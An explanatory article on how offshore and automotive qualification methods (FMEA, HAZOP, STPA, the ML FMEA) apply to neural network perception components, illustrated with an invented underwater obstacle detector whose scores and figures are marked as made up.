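# Adapting engineering technology qualification to neural network components

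## What is technology qualification, and how does a learned component differ from other parts?

Technology qualification is a structured process for producing evidence that an unproven technology will work within stated limits and with a stated level of confidence. The offshore industry uses it for equipment such as new pipes and valves. Defence and automotive engineers have three related methods. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists on a worksheet the ways a part can fail. Technology readiness levels are a scale of how mature a technology is. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. These methods were developed for parts that people design and then build to a written specification. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data, and the methods fit it better in some respects than in others.

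### When no standard applies

Most equipment is approved because it complies with a standard. A design code for pipes, for instance, specifies which methods the manufacturer should use and how much margin to leave. Aardal, McGeorge and Sødahl (2019), in *Technology qualification of flexible pipes based on learnings from previous failures*, describe such codes as accumulated experience, covering the failure mechanisms that the industry has already met. A new product may fail through a mechanism that no code covers, and compliance is then weak evidence that the product will work.

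Aardal and colleagues give the example of flexible pipes, which carry oil and gas up to floating platforms. In some pipes with a three-layer polymer barrier, the carcass (the innermost steel layer) tore off. The polymer had lost plasticiser and shrunk with age, so it no longer gripped the carcass, and the critical load came during a pressure test of a cold pipe. Nobody had listed this failure mechanism, so nothing in the pipes' design, manufacture or operation guarded against it. Aardal and colleagues trace the most severe consequences to this kind of oversight when a new technology is introduced.

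DNV, a Norwegian company whose procedure many offshore operators follow, defines technology qualification in *Technology Qualification* (2021) as providing evidence that a technology will function "within specified limits with an acceptable level of confidence". Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Notes for Technology Qualification* has nearly the same definition, but includes arguments as well as evidence and ties both to a target operating environment. In practice, a qualification has to provide a statement of what the technology must do and within what limits, a list of the ways it might fail, evidence about each one, and a level of confidence. DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-A203 (2019) stresses traceability, so that a reader can follow the chain from a required function to a failure mode, a test, and the test's result.

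Qualification depends heavily on the list of failures. The engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, in an account of how DNV's procedure came about, explains that ordinary certification depends on the technology being familiar, whereas for an innovation the engineers must first identify how it can fail to know which tests to run. Even a proven technology counts as new when it is moved to a new environment, according to DNV GL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2012), an earlier edition of the same practice.

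### The example: an obstacle detector under water

The following example is invented, including all figures about the vehicle. A company runs a small uncrewed vehicle that inspects the steel legs of offshore platforms. A camera looks ahead, lamps light the water, and a neural network draws a box around every obstacle it finds in the image, whether a rope, net, mooring line or steel beam. Other software then stops the vehicle or steers it away. The company requires the detector to report any obstacle at least 5 cm wide within 3 m, which leaves the vehicle time to stop when travelling at half a metre per second.

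Obstacles can be detected without a learned component. *Odometry-Aided Real-Time Mapping for Underwater Robots Using Forward-Looking Sonar* (2026) describes a system that cleans up sonar images, picks out echoes and joins them into boundaries, and an engineer could examine each step separately. The invented detector is instead a long chain of simple arithmetic that isn't divided into such steps, and its result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

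To set the network's parameters, the company collects 20,000 images from two sites and pays people to draw a box, called a label, around each obstacle. A training algorithm runs the network on the images, measures how far its boxes are from the labels, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The measure of error is called the loss function. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), it covers missed objects, wrong object types and misplaced boxes, and training rarely brings it to zero. A network that makes no errors on its training images may still make errors on new ones.

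The company therefore keeps some labelled images out of training and tests the finished network on them. Two scores matter most. Recall is the share of real obstacles that the network finds:

recall = obstacles found / (obstacles found + obstacles missed)

Precision is the share of its reports that correspond to a real obstacle. A false report lowers precision but usually only wastes time, whereas the company can lose a vehicle because of a missed rope, which lowers recall.

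### Five assumptions about a part

Qualification assumes that engineers can specify what a part must do and list its failure modes, that its failures have physical or traceable causes, that results from testing a sample apply in use, and that the part stays the same after approval. None of these five assumptions holds perfectly for a pipe or a valve, and training a component weakens all of them further, some more than others.

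A shutdown valve shows what a good specification looks like. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives students the example of a valve that must close within 15 seconds, and if it takes longer it has failed. The company wrote a similar requirement for the detector's job above, but it cannot write a rule for which patterns of pixels amount to a rope. If it could, it would hardly need a learned component. The National Academies committee concludes that the specification of such a component is its set of training examples, and that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. For images that fall between the examples, safety depends on the hope that the component will give similar images suitably similar answers.

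The examples may also be wrong. Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Why Domain Matters*, compared the original labels for 4,260 underwater photographs with a professional revision. The original set labelled 34,433 sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish, and the revision labelled 72,982. Corrections were about 1.9 times as frequent in low-visibility images as in clear ones, and about four times as frequent for small animals as for large ones. A thin rope in murky water combines two conditions that went with more labelling errors, small size and low visibility, though the study covered animals and not ropes. A company can pay for better labels, but an engineer reviewing the detector's specification would still have to check thousands of them.

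The detector's failure modes are easier to list than to trace to their causes. A failure mode is the way in which an item fails to do what its users require of it. Lundteigen and Rausand give four for a pump: no output, too little, too much, or too much fluctuation. The detector has an equally short list, since it can miss an obstacle, report one that is not there, put the box in the wrong place or answer too late. An engineer can trace the pump's low output to a worn impeller or a blocked inlet. For the detector, the engineer would need to know which images lead to a miss, and nobody can read that from the parameters. The National Academies committee mentions a classifier meant to tell bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, which would not obviously have appeared in a list of bear-related failure modes.

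The assumption about causes depends on the distinction in safety engineering between random and systematic failures. A random failure, such as a seal wearing out or a circuit burning through, occurs at an unpredictable time, usually through physical degradation, and engineers can assign it a rate. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in specification, design or data, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples include a programming error and a valve installed in the wrong direction. Such a mistake may go undiscovered for years until those conditions occur. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove the cause.

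The detector's camera, lamps and processor fail at random like any other hardware, but the trained network does not wear out. If it misses a grey rope against grey steel in one image, it will miss the rope again whenever it receives that image, so its failures are systematic. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a failure to a faulty line of code, correct it and show that the correction works. The network's failures can't be traced this way, so the company can only guess that the data had too few grey ropes, add more and train again. Retraining changes parameters throughout the network and may break something that worked. The National Academies committee therefore finds that the established safeguards against systematic software failures do not generally suit technologies that are not built from a specification.

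### Why a good test result may not carry over

A tensile test on a steel sample provides evidence about the whole pipe because the sample and the pipe have the same composition and obey the same physics. A learned component is tested on a sample of inputs, and the result applies in service only if the inputs there resemble that sample. Engineers therefore begin by writing down the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work. The National Academies committee gives the example of a driving system restricted to freeways, daytime and good weather. For the inspection vehicle, the ODD might include depths of 10 to 150 m, visibility of at least 4 m, and steel structures of the kinds in the training images.

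Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. The committee distinguishes three causes, all of which could affect the vehicle. Its training images may leave out part of the ODD, such as winter. Some of the images may be simulated, like those in *Learning Underwater Active Perception in Simulation* (Cardaillac and Dansereau, 2025), which uses computer renderings of ten types of water to train a network that predicts image quality. The mix of situations may also change, as when drifting nets, rare at the first two sites, are common at the third. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to gain it on frequent ones, so accuracy suffers when rare cases become common.

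An average score can hide how much conditions affect a detector's performance. In a preliminary study, Wille and colleagues trained one detector on a mixture of underwater images and measured a recall of 0.801 over the whole test set. Recall was 0.875 in high visibility and 0.759 in low visibility, so the detector missed 12 or 13 of every 100 animals in clear water and about 24 in murky water. Their later, larger study used three detectors of different designs. On average, the detectors' mAP50, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and false detections, was 0.17 lower in low visibility than in high visibility.

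Turbidity causes some of this loss even without distribution shift. *Beyond Aesthetics* (2026) reports that models trained and tested on equally turbid images still did worse as turbidity rose, because the water had removed information from the picture. Training on turbid images did help in medium and high turbidity. The company can fill a gap in the data by collecting more, but it needs a narrower ODD or another sensor where the camera cannot see a rope.

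Both studies by Wille and colleagues drew their training and test images from the same collections, so performance could fall further at an entirely new site. In *Underwater Fish Detection using Deep Learning for Water Power Applications* (2018), a fish detector scored 0.0055 on mean average precision, a related measure, at a site absent from its training data. After training on images from that site, it scored 0.3856. Detectors are much better now, and these figures don't indicate current accuracy, but a test at the original sites would not have revealed the failure at the new one.

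A written ODD helps only if the vehicle can detect when it is outside the ODD. A pressure gauge measures depth well enough. Visibility is harder to measure, and if a second learned component estimates it from the camera image, that component will also make errors. The vehicle can also encounter something unfamiliar within the ODD, such as a type of fishing net that did not exist when the company collected its images. The National Academies committee recommends separate novelty detectors, but concedes that their validity depends on the assumption that known novelties resemble future ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

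The last assumption, that the part stays the same after approval, holds rather well for the network in one respect, because frozen parameters do not corrode. But the underwater images it receives change with season, weather, plankton and depth. The committee's remedy is an "outer loop" in which operators detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the component. Retraining keeps the detector adequate, but it also replaces the part that the company qualified. DNV's process provides for renewed qualification after modifications, and Aardal and colleagues warn from their experience with pipes that small modifications can make a huge difference. It is difficult to say how large a modification retraining is, because every parameter may change a little.

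### Supplement the methods, or change the component

Two publications set out the starting positions on how to handle these differences. In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes" but that these processes need supplements. Engineers should still, for example, search for single points of failure and analyse the effects of failed parts. The group, at the University of York, offers one procedure for the autonomous system as a whole and another, named AMLAS, for its learned components. AMLAS covers, in order, the component's role and requirements, the data, the training, an independent test and behaviour on the real hardware. Each phase contributes evidence to a safety case. Engineers have applied AMLAS to wildfire detection from satellites and to emergency braking for pedestrians.

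The National Academies committee, whose report describes knowledge as of the end of 2024, puts more weight on what does not carry over. It contrasts a 2019 figure of 97 per cent accuracy for an image classifier with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it calls a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The comparison is loose, because the share of photographs misclassified is not a rate of failure in operation, and the classifier is old. The committee also objects that current machine learning components discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions, which does not depend on either number. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich making a similar point, that machine learning researchers have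 generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

Both groups keep hazard analysis and want the surrounding system to catch the component's errors. On the inspection vehicle, for example, a sonar could stop the vehicle when the camera misses a rope. Their disagreement is limited to the component itself. McDermid and colleagues would build a case for the detector from evidence about its data, training and tests. The committee wants developers to redesign such components to hold a verified accuracy throughout the ODD, using training data engineered scenario by scenario. It calls for a new engineering discipline to do this.

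The evidence from underwater images gives the committee good reason to distrust a single overall score, but its argument does not rule out requiring separate results for murky water under the York procedure. A harder problem, which McDermid and colleagues acknowledge, is that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs. A qualification has to state a level of confidence, so a company that followed their procedure for its obstacle detector would still have to justify that level in some other way.

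## Can failure mode and effects analysis describe how a neural network fails?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to produce the list of failures that a qualification depends on. A team goes through a product item by item and traces each possible failure to its effect on the whole system. The team can apply the method to a neural network by treating the network as a single item and listing the ways its output can be wrong. The resulting worksheet describes how a failure affects the system fairly well, but it is much weaker on why the failure happens and how often.

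### The worksheet and its scores

An FMEA worksheet has a row for each failure and a column for each detail the team must establish about it. For one of the inspection vehicle's lamps, the team enters the item (the lamp), its function (to light the water ahead) and a failure mode, such as giving no light. The team then records the effect, here a dark image in which the detector finds nothing, and scores its severity from 1 to 10. Next, the team enters the cause, perhaps water leaking past a seal, and a score for occurrence, which is how likely the failure is.

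The team also lists the controls, which are the existing measures for preventing or finding the failure, such as a pressure test of every lamp. A detection score rates how well these controls would find the failure, and a high score is again bad. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) gives a score of 1 when the team is most likely to find the failure and 10 when it is least likely to. The remaining columns hold the planned action, the person responsible, a deadline and the new scores once the action is complete.

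*Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), published by the German car industry's association, VDA, describes a seven-step process in which scoring is the fifth step. Before scoring, the team sets the scope, maps the system's structure, assigns functions to its elements and links the possible malfunctions to one another. Afterwards, it reduces the risks and documents the results.

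Teams have traditionally multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN), and dealt with the highest numbers first:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000 and has a well-known flaw. A failure that scores 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detection gets 9 × 2 × 4 = 72. Another failure with scores of 4, 5 and 4 gets 80, so the team would deal with it first, although it is far less severe. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product has no clear meaning. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to make the number less subjective and more consistent, some of which use machine learning on historical and operational data that a new component doesn't have.

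The FMEA handbook that the American and German car industries published jointly in 2019 replaced the risk priority number with an action priority of high, medium or low. The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The team no longer multiplies the scores, but it still needs all three.

### From parts to outputs

In a pump, the impeller, the seal and the bearing each have a function, so a team can work out what happens when each one fails. The smallest parts of a network are its parameters, the numbers by which it multiplies signals before adding the results together. No single parameter has the function of finding ropes. Its influence depends on the image and on all the other parameters, and a small change to it usually makes no noticeable difference. A worksheet row for one parameter would therefore have no function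 to list, and so no failure mode. FMEA is easier to apply to the hardware around the network. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) applies standard FMEA to vehicle cameras, and a memory fault that corrupts a parameter belongs in the processor's worksheet.

A team could analyse larger parts of the network. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) does this for an underwater vehicle that finds its dock with a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detector. It adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which a team combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late" with whatever flows through the system, and considers what each deviation would lead to. The paper applies its version to the vehicle, the development of the model and the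 inside of the network.

The rows for the vehicle are concrete. For example, if the detector receives no data from the camera, the vehicle may follow an erratic path, and an acoustic guidance system can serve as a backup. Inside the network, the analysis defines two elements, feature extraction and object detection. One possible failure is that the feature extraction layers extract features inaccurately. An engineer can do little with this entry, because it only restates that the detector got the image wrong. The rows for development are more useful, since they trace low accuracy to labelling mistakes and to missing or incomplete data.

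The practical choice is therefore to analyse the network by its outputs. The VDA volume similarly recommends that, for software in general, the team examine what the software does and how its logic can fail, not individual lines of code.

### Five rows for the underwater detector

Suppose that the detector also labels each box as a rope, net, mooring line or beam, and that the vehicle keeps farther away from ropes and nets, which can catch a thruster, than from steel. A first worksheet might contain these rows, in which all the scores are invented:

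| Failure mode | Effect on the vehicle | S | Suspected cause | O | Control before release | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object: no box around a rope within 3 m | Runs into the rope; may be lost | 8 | Few training images of thin ropes in murky water | 6 | Test on images kept out of training | 5 | 240 |
| False object: a box in open water | Stops for nothing; inspection takes longer | 3 | Lamps light up drifting particles | 7 | Same test | 3 | 63 |
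| Wrong class: a net labelled as a beam | Passes too close; net catches a thruster | 7 | Few training images of nets lying against steel | 4 | Same test | 4 | 112 |
| Wrong position: box too far to one side | Steers into the edge of the obstacle | 6 | Carelessly drawn labels | 4 | Comparison with carefully checked labels | 3 | 72 |
| Late output: box arrives after the time limit | Stops too late | 7 | Processor overheats and slows down | 3 | Timing test on the vehicle's own processor | 2 | 42 |

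The failure modes follow from the form of the output, so the team can be fairly sure it has covered every way the result for a single image can be wrong. It can also collect evidence about effects by feeding deliberately wrong boxes to the steering software in a simulator or test tank and watching what the vehicle does.

Severity requires more judgement, because it depends on the situation. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same missed object can be hazardous nearby and harmless far away. The company may lose its vehicle if the network misses a rope two metres ahead, whereas missing a rope well off to the side does no harm. The team can split the row by situation, which multiplies the rows, or score the worst case, which gives almost every miss the same high score.

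The entries under "suspected cause" are guesses. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) reports that a machine learning system fits very smoothly into an FMEA of a clinical process. But its worksheet lists only a hardware failure, an unstable model or an improper input as causes of a wrong prediction. These causes are broad enough to fit almost any model, and an engineer who reads "improper input" still doesn't know which images the network is likely to get wrong. The company can look for more specific causes by sorting the detector's misses by visibility, rope thickness and background. If most of the misses involve thin ropes in murky water, it can add such images to the training data, retrain the network and check whether the misses become rarer.

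Occurrence seems the easiest score to base on evidence, because a test produces a count of misses. The same medical study defines the scores numerically, from failures in fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases ("failure unlikely") to failures in more than 5 per cent ("failures inevitable"). On this scale, the underwater detector that Wille and colleagues tested would get the worst score in both clear and murky water, although it missed about twice as many animals in murky water. To support a figure below 0.01 per cent, the company would need well over 10,000 test images with obstacles, but it has 20,000 images in total, most of them used for training. A test also measures misses as a share of test cases, and converting that share into a rate of failures in operation raises further problems.

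Without a measurement, the team relies on judgement. A risk table in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates the likelihood that a shift in the data will make a car's perception miss something as "Medium: rare input". Nobody can check that rating without knowing how rare the input is on the roads where the car will drive. Differences in judgement can also change the order of the rows. If one engineer rates the occurrence of the missed rope at 4 instead of 6, its RPN falls to 160. If a colleague also rates the occurrence of the mislabelled net at 7 instead of 4, its RPN rises to 196 and it moves to the top. *The ML FMEA in Action* presents a version of FMEA that covers the steps of training a model and includes scoring criteria tailored to machine learning. Clearer criteria should bring the two engineers' scores closer together, though they don't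 supply the missing data.

Detection is the hardest score to justify. A test on held-out images finds the failures that those images provoke, but the team can't tell what share of all failures these are without knowing about the ones the test missed. Scores are easier to justify for failures during operation, which car makers cover in a supplement called FMEA for monitoring and system response. According to the VDA volume, the supplement replaces occurrence with how often the failure happens in the customer's use, and adds a score for how well the system notices the failure and responds. The company could hang ropes in a test tank, count those that the camera misses, and measure how many of them the sonar detects in time.

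### Published adaptations for perception

Salay adapted FMEA to classification models in 2019 and applied this "classification FMEA" to a driving case, according to Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025). The method traces how a wrong classification affects the control of the vehicle. The driving case used a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class, and Salay and his colleagues discussed how the results could guide improvements to the model. For the underwater detector, such an analysis would split the rows for missed, false and mislabelled objects into specific confusions. With four types of obstacle and "nothing" as a fifth possibility, the detector can confuse one with another in 5 × 4 = 20 ways. A single accuracy figure for all 20 would be of little use, because mistaking a beam for a net causes a detour, while mistaking a net for nothing can lead to the loss of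 the vehicle. The driving case shows that engineers can carry out the analysis on a real network, but not that they would find failures that a simpler worksheet misses.

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the HAZOP guidewords to perception systems. "Other than" means a wrong class, such as a static object in place of a pedestrian. "Reverse" means a wrong sign, as when an approaching pedestrian seems to be moving away. They dropped "before" and "after", which concern the order of events, and added "intermittent", for an object that the system detects in some images but misses in others. They concede that several of their ten guidewords overlap and might reduce to false positives and false negatives.

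The best evidence offered for the timing guidewords is the fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg. The car's software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it detected the impending collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, which is a "late" failure. In the seconds before that, its classification of her had changed several times, which is an "intermittent" failure. Each change made the software discard the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would move along the turning lanes rather than across the road. An analyst who considered each image separately would have found the wrong classes but not the lost record.

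"Intermittent" also describes a failure missing from the five rows above. Suppose the underwater vehicle stops only after the detector finds an obstacle in three consecutive images, so that a stray false report doesn't halt it. If the detector repeatedly finds a certain rope in two images and misses it in the third, its recall for that rope is 67 per cent, but the vehicle never stops for it.

Molloy and McDermid illustrate the method with a partial analysis of an automated lane-keeping system, broken down from the complete feature to the individual sensors. Their table has columns for the deviation, hazard, situation, consequences and causes, and ends with safety requirements, but has no column for occurrence. The requirements matter because AMLAS, the York procedure for learned components, starts from them, and Molloy and McDermid knew of no analysis method that would help to identify them.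 They also found that many deviations are harmless. One car's system mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, and the danger depends on the road and on whether the car slows down in front of other traffic.

The car industry's handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) examined whether this list suits products with embedded AI. They added an eighth way, "early function", mainly so that engineers would think of it and classify it consistently. They also separated outputs that vary continuously, such as a distance, from those that fall into categories, such as a speed limit.

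Campean and colleagues analysed a cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed, before anyone had chosen a design for it. Drivers of existing systems had complained of missed signs and of harsh braking after the car read a limit that was too low. The categories worked, with some exceptions for the speed limit. "Excessive" and "degraded" do not apply to a speed limit, which is either right or wrong, whereas a distance can be too large and so count as excessive. They could analyse the speed limit and the distance to the sign separately, because the system may report the right distance to a sign it has misread.

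The underwater detector has the same mixture, with a category for the type of obstacle, continuous values for the box and a time limit. The extended list would help the company's engineers fill in the failure mode column consistently. Campean and colleagues call their case a preliminary validation, which covers only the failure modes and leaves effects, causes and tests to a later stage. They expect tests based on the FMEA to cover the AI components as well. Such tests would cover every type of wrong output, but to test for missed signs, somebody would still have to decide which signs to show the camera and in which weather.

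### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers FMEA and other methods from hardware safety unsuitable for AI. Hardware engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it fails at random. Software fails systematically, so Khlaaf considers measuring its safety through random failures infeasible and a distraction from the design problems that cause the failures. She also argues that FMEA concentrates on defects in single components and so misses emergent failures, which arise from how components interact, even when each one works as intended.

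The argument about random failures fully applies to failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, a quantitative relative of FMEA that engineers use to calculate safety metrics for electronics from failure rates. According to the VDA volume, this method has very limited potential in pure software, for which no standard failure probabilities exist. A functional FMEA, by contrast, starts from what the component should do, and the team can write down a failure mode, its effect, a suspected cause and a control without a failure rate. The York table and the eight categories of Campean and colleagues contain no rates. Systematic causes also fit into the worksheet, as "few training images of thin ropes in murky water" does above. Khlaaf's statement that the analysis of failure modes lies outside the scope of FMEA is therefore too strong. Her description of machine learning models as non-deterministic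 is also too strong, at least for a frozen detector, which draws the same boxes whenever it receives the same image.

The reply doesn't justify the ranking, however, because both the RPN and the action priority need an occurrence score, and for a network this comes from either a test set with limited coverage or somebody's opinion. A company can use the detector's worksheet to decide what to test and what to build around the detector, but using the totals as evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable would be unwise.

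Khlaaf's point about emergent failures is harder to answer. The team would list the sonar as a control for missed ropes in the detector's worksheet, and the camera as a control in the sonar's worksheet. But both may miss a thin rope hanging close to a steel leg, because the rope is grey against grey in the image and its faint echo is lost next to the strong echo from the steel. FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so neither worksheet would have a row for both sensors missing the rope and the vehicle hitting it. Khlaaf recommends that developers first define the operational design domain and then assess hazards for the whole system, using a framework built on the US defence standard MIL-STD-882E.

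### The German car industry's alternatives

The VDA co-published the FMEA handbook, yet its position is closer to Khlaaf's than one might expect. Its 2025 volume, a non-binding recommendation for software, including AI models, criticises companies for still using methods designed mainly for hardware. It finds that the latest version of FMEA is limited as a method for software, and that existing analyses often take too much time and labour and still overlook risks, for instance because nobody identified the relevant operating conditions. An FMEA covers only the functions and states the team knows about at the time. The volume warns that this matters especially for software, where complex changes of state and emergent behaviour can occur.

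The VDA nevertheless keeps FMEA among the 15 methods it compares by phase of development, and it often recommends combining several. Common cause analysis would suit the example of the rope beside the steel leg, because the team looks for a single cause that could defeat several supposedly independent functions. In an event tree analysis, the team starts from an event, such as a missed rope, and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. If the sonar detects the rope, the vehicle stops. If it doesn't, an alarm on the thruster's electric current may cut the power in time for the company to recover a tangled vehicle, and if the alarm fails too, the vehicle is lost. The team could put a probability on each branch for hardware, but the VDA notes that reliable probabilities do not exist for software, so the tree usually shows only the possible outcomes.

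The 15 also include HAZOP and design review based on failure mode, in which a team analyses a change to a product instead of the whole product. This review would give the company a starting point each time it retrains the network, but engineers normally begin it by describing exactly what has changed, and retraining may change every parameter.

### STPA and failures in which nothing fails

Of the 15 methods, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) differs most from FMEA. Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the principle that safety is a control problem. In this view, an accident happens because something or someone did not keep the system within safe limits, whether or not a part failed. Thomas (2012) explains in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that STPA is meant to catch causes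 that traditional techniques overlook, such as flawed requirements.

A team begins an STPA by listing the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. For each command, the team considers whether it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the team looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command.

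One of the inspection vehicle's commands is "stop". Not giving it is unsafe when there is a rope ahead, and one scenario is that the detector missed the rope, as in the FMEA. Giving the command can also be unsafe, because a vehicle that cuts its thrusters beside a platform leg may drift into the steel. In another scenario, the vehicle hits the rope although the detector meets its requirement and the software reacts as designed. At its usual speed, the vehicle has six seconds to stop for an obstacle that the detector reports at the required 3 m. A current from behind that adds half a metre per second reduces this to three seconds, which is too short. The detector's FMEA has no row for this because none of the detector's outputs was wrong.

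*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) favours STPA for this breadth, as it covers both faults and cases in which an AI component works as built but not well enough. However, STPA does not rank anything by likelihood. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA as dealing with failures and their risk, and STPA as dealing with the structure of control and feedback, including the people involved. *Beyond the ML Model* applied both methods to the development of a text-to-image system, with three analyses by each. Each analysis took the lead researcher about 10 to 12 hours. The FMEAs produced failure modes with risk priority numbers, while the STPAs produced unsafe control actions and matching safety requirements. A company that needs requirements for its detector may therefore get more from STPA for about the same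 effort, although one researcher's hours on one system are weak evidence of how much effort each method takes.

Molloy and McDermid consider STPA useful for analysing a whole vehicle, but prefer guidewords for perception, where information flows from a sensor to a decision. The inspection company could likewise combine the two, using STPA to identify which detector errors matter and the output-level worksheet to list them. Neither analysis would explain why the network missed the rope. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) finds that information about failures in operation is normally enough to identify root causes in conventional components, because engineers understand how these work. For learned components, it proposes DeepSTPA, an extension that adds model development to the control loops. The analysis then includes the people who collect the images, draw the labels and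 train the network, whose work the company can inspect and change.

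## Does the analysis work better on the training process than on the model?

The steps that produced a network are easier to inspect than its parameters. Process FMEA, which analyzes how a product is made rather than the product itself, applies to these steps with few changes. It is better than analyzing the network at finding causes that somebody can correct, but it provides little evidence of how the finished network will behave.

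### Treating training as a production line

Car makers first used process FMEA in their factories. A team takes one production step at a time, such as tightening a bolt, and works out how it could go wrong, how that would affect the car and how anyone would notice. The approach suits learned components, whose failures are systematic, because a vague data request or a careless instruction to annotators is a fixed cause that the company can remove.

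In April 2025, Paul Schmitt of Torc, a developer of self-driving vehicles, and five co-authors, one from the testing company TÜV Rheinland, published the ML FMEA, a version of the analysis for machine learning. It treats the model as the output of a process, much as a car door is the output of a press line.

Schmitt and his co-authors want to fill a gap in the standards. An annex to ISO 21448, which covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault, calls for an analysis of how developers train a model before release. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, requires acceptable training data and testing that follows best practice. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods. Torc finds that these documents set the task but don't prescribe techniques for it. The gap is somewhat narrower than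 this suggests, because AMLAS, the York procedure, already requires evidence about data, training and tests, and the HAZOP-like study of the docking vehicle included rows for model development. But neither provides a ready-made FMEA worksheet for every step.

### One missing winter in eleven steps

The ML FMEA divides development into eleven steps and lists several possible failures for each. Suppose the underwater detector's 20,000 images were all taken between May and September, when the sea is calm enough for survey work. In winter, storms stir up sediment and less daylight reaches the upper part of the platform, so images look different even when visibility stays above the required 4 m. The table follows this fault through the pipeline.

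| Step | A failure listed by Torc | The missing winter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Incomplete request | The request names two sites but no months |
| 2. Collect data | Too little data collected | The survey boat sails only in summer |
| 3. Ingest data | Delays or gaps in the transfer | All the images arrive |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt or unsuitable data | Every file is in order |
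| 5. Preprocess data | Incorrect scaling | Scaling is correct and changes nothing |
| 6. Train model | Overfitting (learning the training images too closely) | The network learns what ropes look like in summer |
| 7. Tune model | Poor settings | The team picks the settings that work best in summer |
| 8. Analyse model | Reliance on a single score | Several scores all look good |
| 9. Deploy model | Inadequate computing hardware | The network runs fast enough on the vehicle |
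| 10. Validate model | Unrepresentative test set | The test images come from the same summer trips, and the detector passes |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | No feedback from use | Staff reviewing January recordings find missed ropes |

Deployment comes before validation in this list because it means moving the network onto the vehicle's own processor, where the company then tests it.

The fault is easiest to catch in the data request. The paper recommends defining the problem clearly and consulting people who know the operating conditions, and a vehicle pilot would probably have mentioned the winter sediment. It also recommends that requests specify season, time of day or weather where these matter. Oddly, it mentions changing seasons only where requests or collections take too long and the model learns from outdated data, not where they leave a season out.

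The data validation checks in the paper mostly look for wrong formats, outliers, missing values, duplicates and faulty sensors. A set of sharp, correctly stored summer photographs would pass them all, even with no winter images. To detect the gap, the company would have to count the images by month, and anyone who thought of that would probably have included winter in the request.

Validation in step 10 is the last chance to find the gap before the detector is used. The paper warns that a test set derived from the training data gives false confidence, and it recommends an independent one. But an independent test set would have the same gap if a second team collected new images the following July. The company therefore needs to plan its test set from the ODD, with enough images for each season, depth and level of visibility. After release, a monitor that compares incoming images with the training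 images might still raise an alarm before the vehicle hits a rope.

### The worksheet row

The ML FMEA template keeps most columns of an ordinary process FMEA. It changes the four columns for the pipeline step, failure mode, causes and current controls, and comes with entries already in them. The row below shows how the missing winter might be recorded. The failure comes from the paper, but the vehicle details and all the scores are invented.

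| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | 1. Collect data requests |
| Failure mode | Incomplete data request |
| Effect | Detector misses ropes in winter; vehicle may be lost |
| Severity | 8 |
| Cause | Nobody specified the seasons |
| Occurrence | 5 |
| Current control | Test on images kept out of training |
| Detection | 9 |
| RPN | 8 × 5 × 9 = 360 |
| Recommended action | Request images from every month of operation; collect a separate winter test set |
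| Owner | Head of data collection |
| RPN after the action | 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 |

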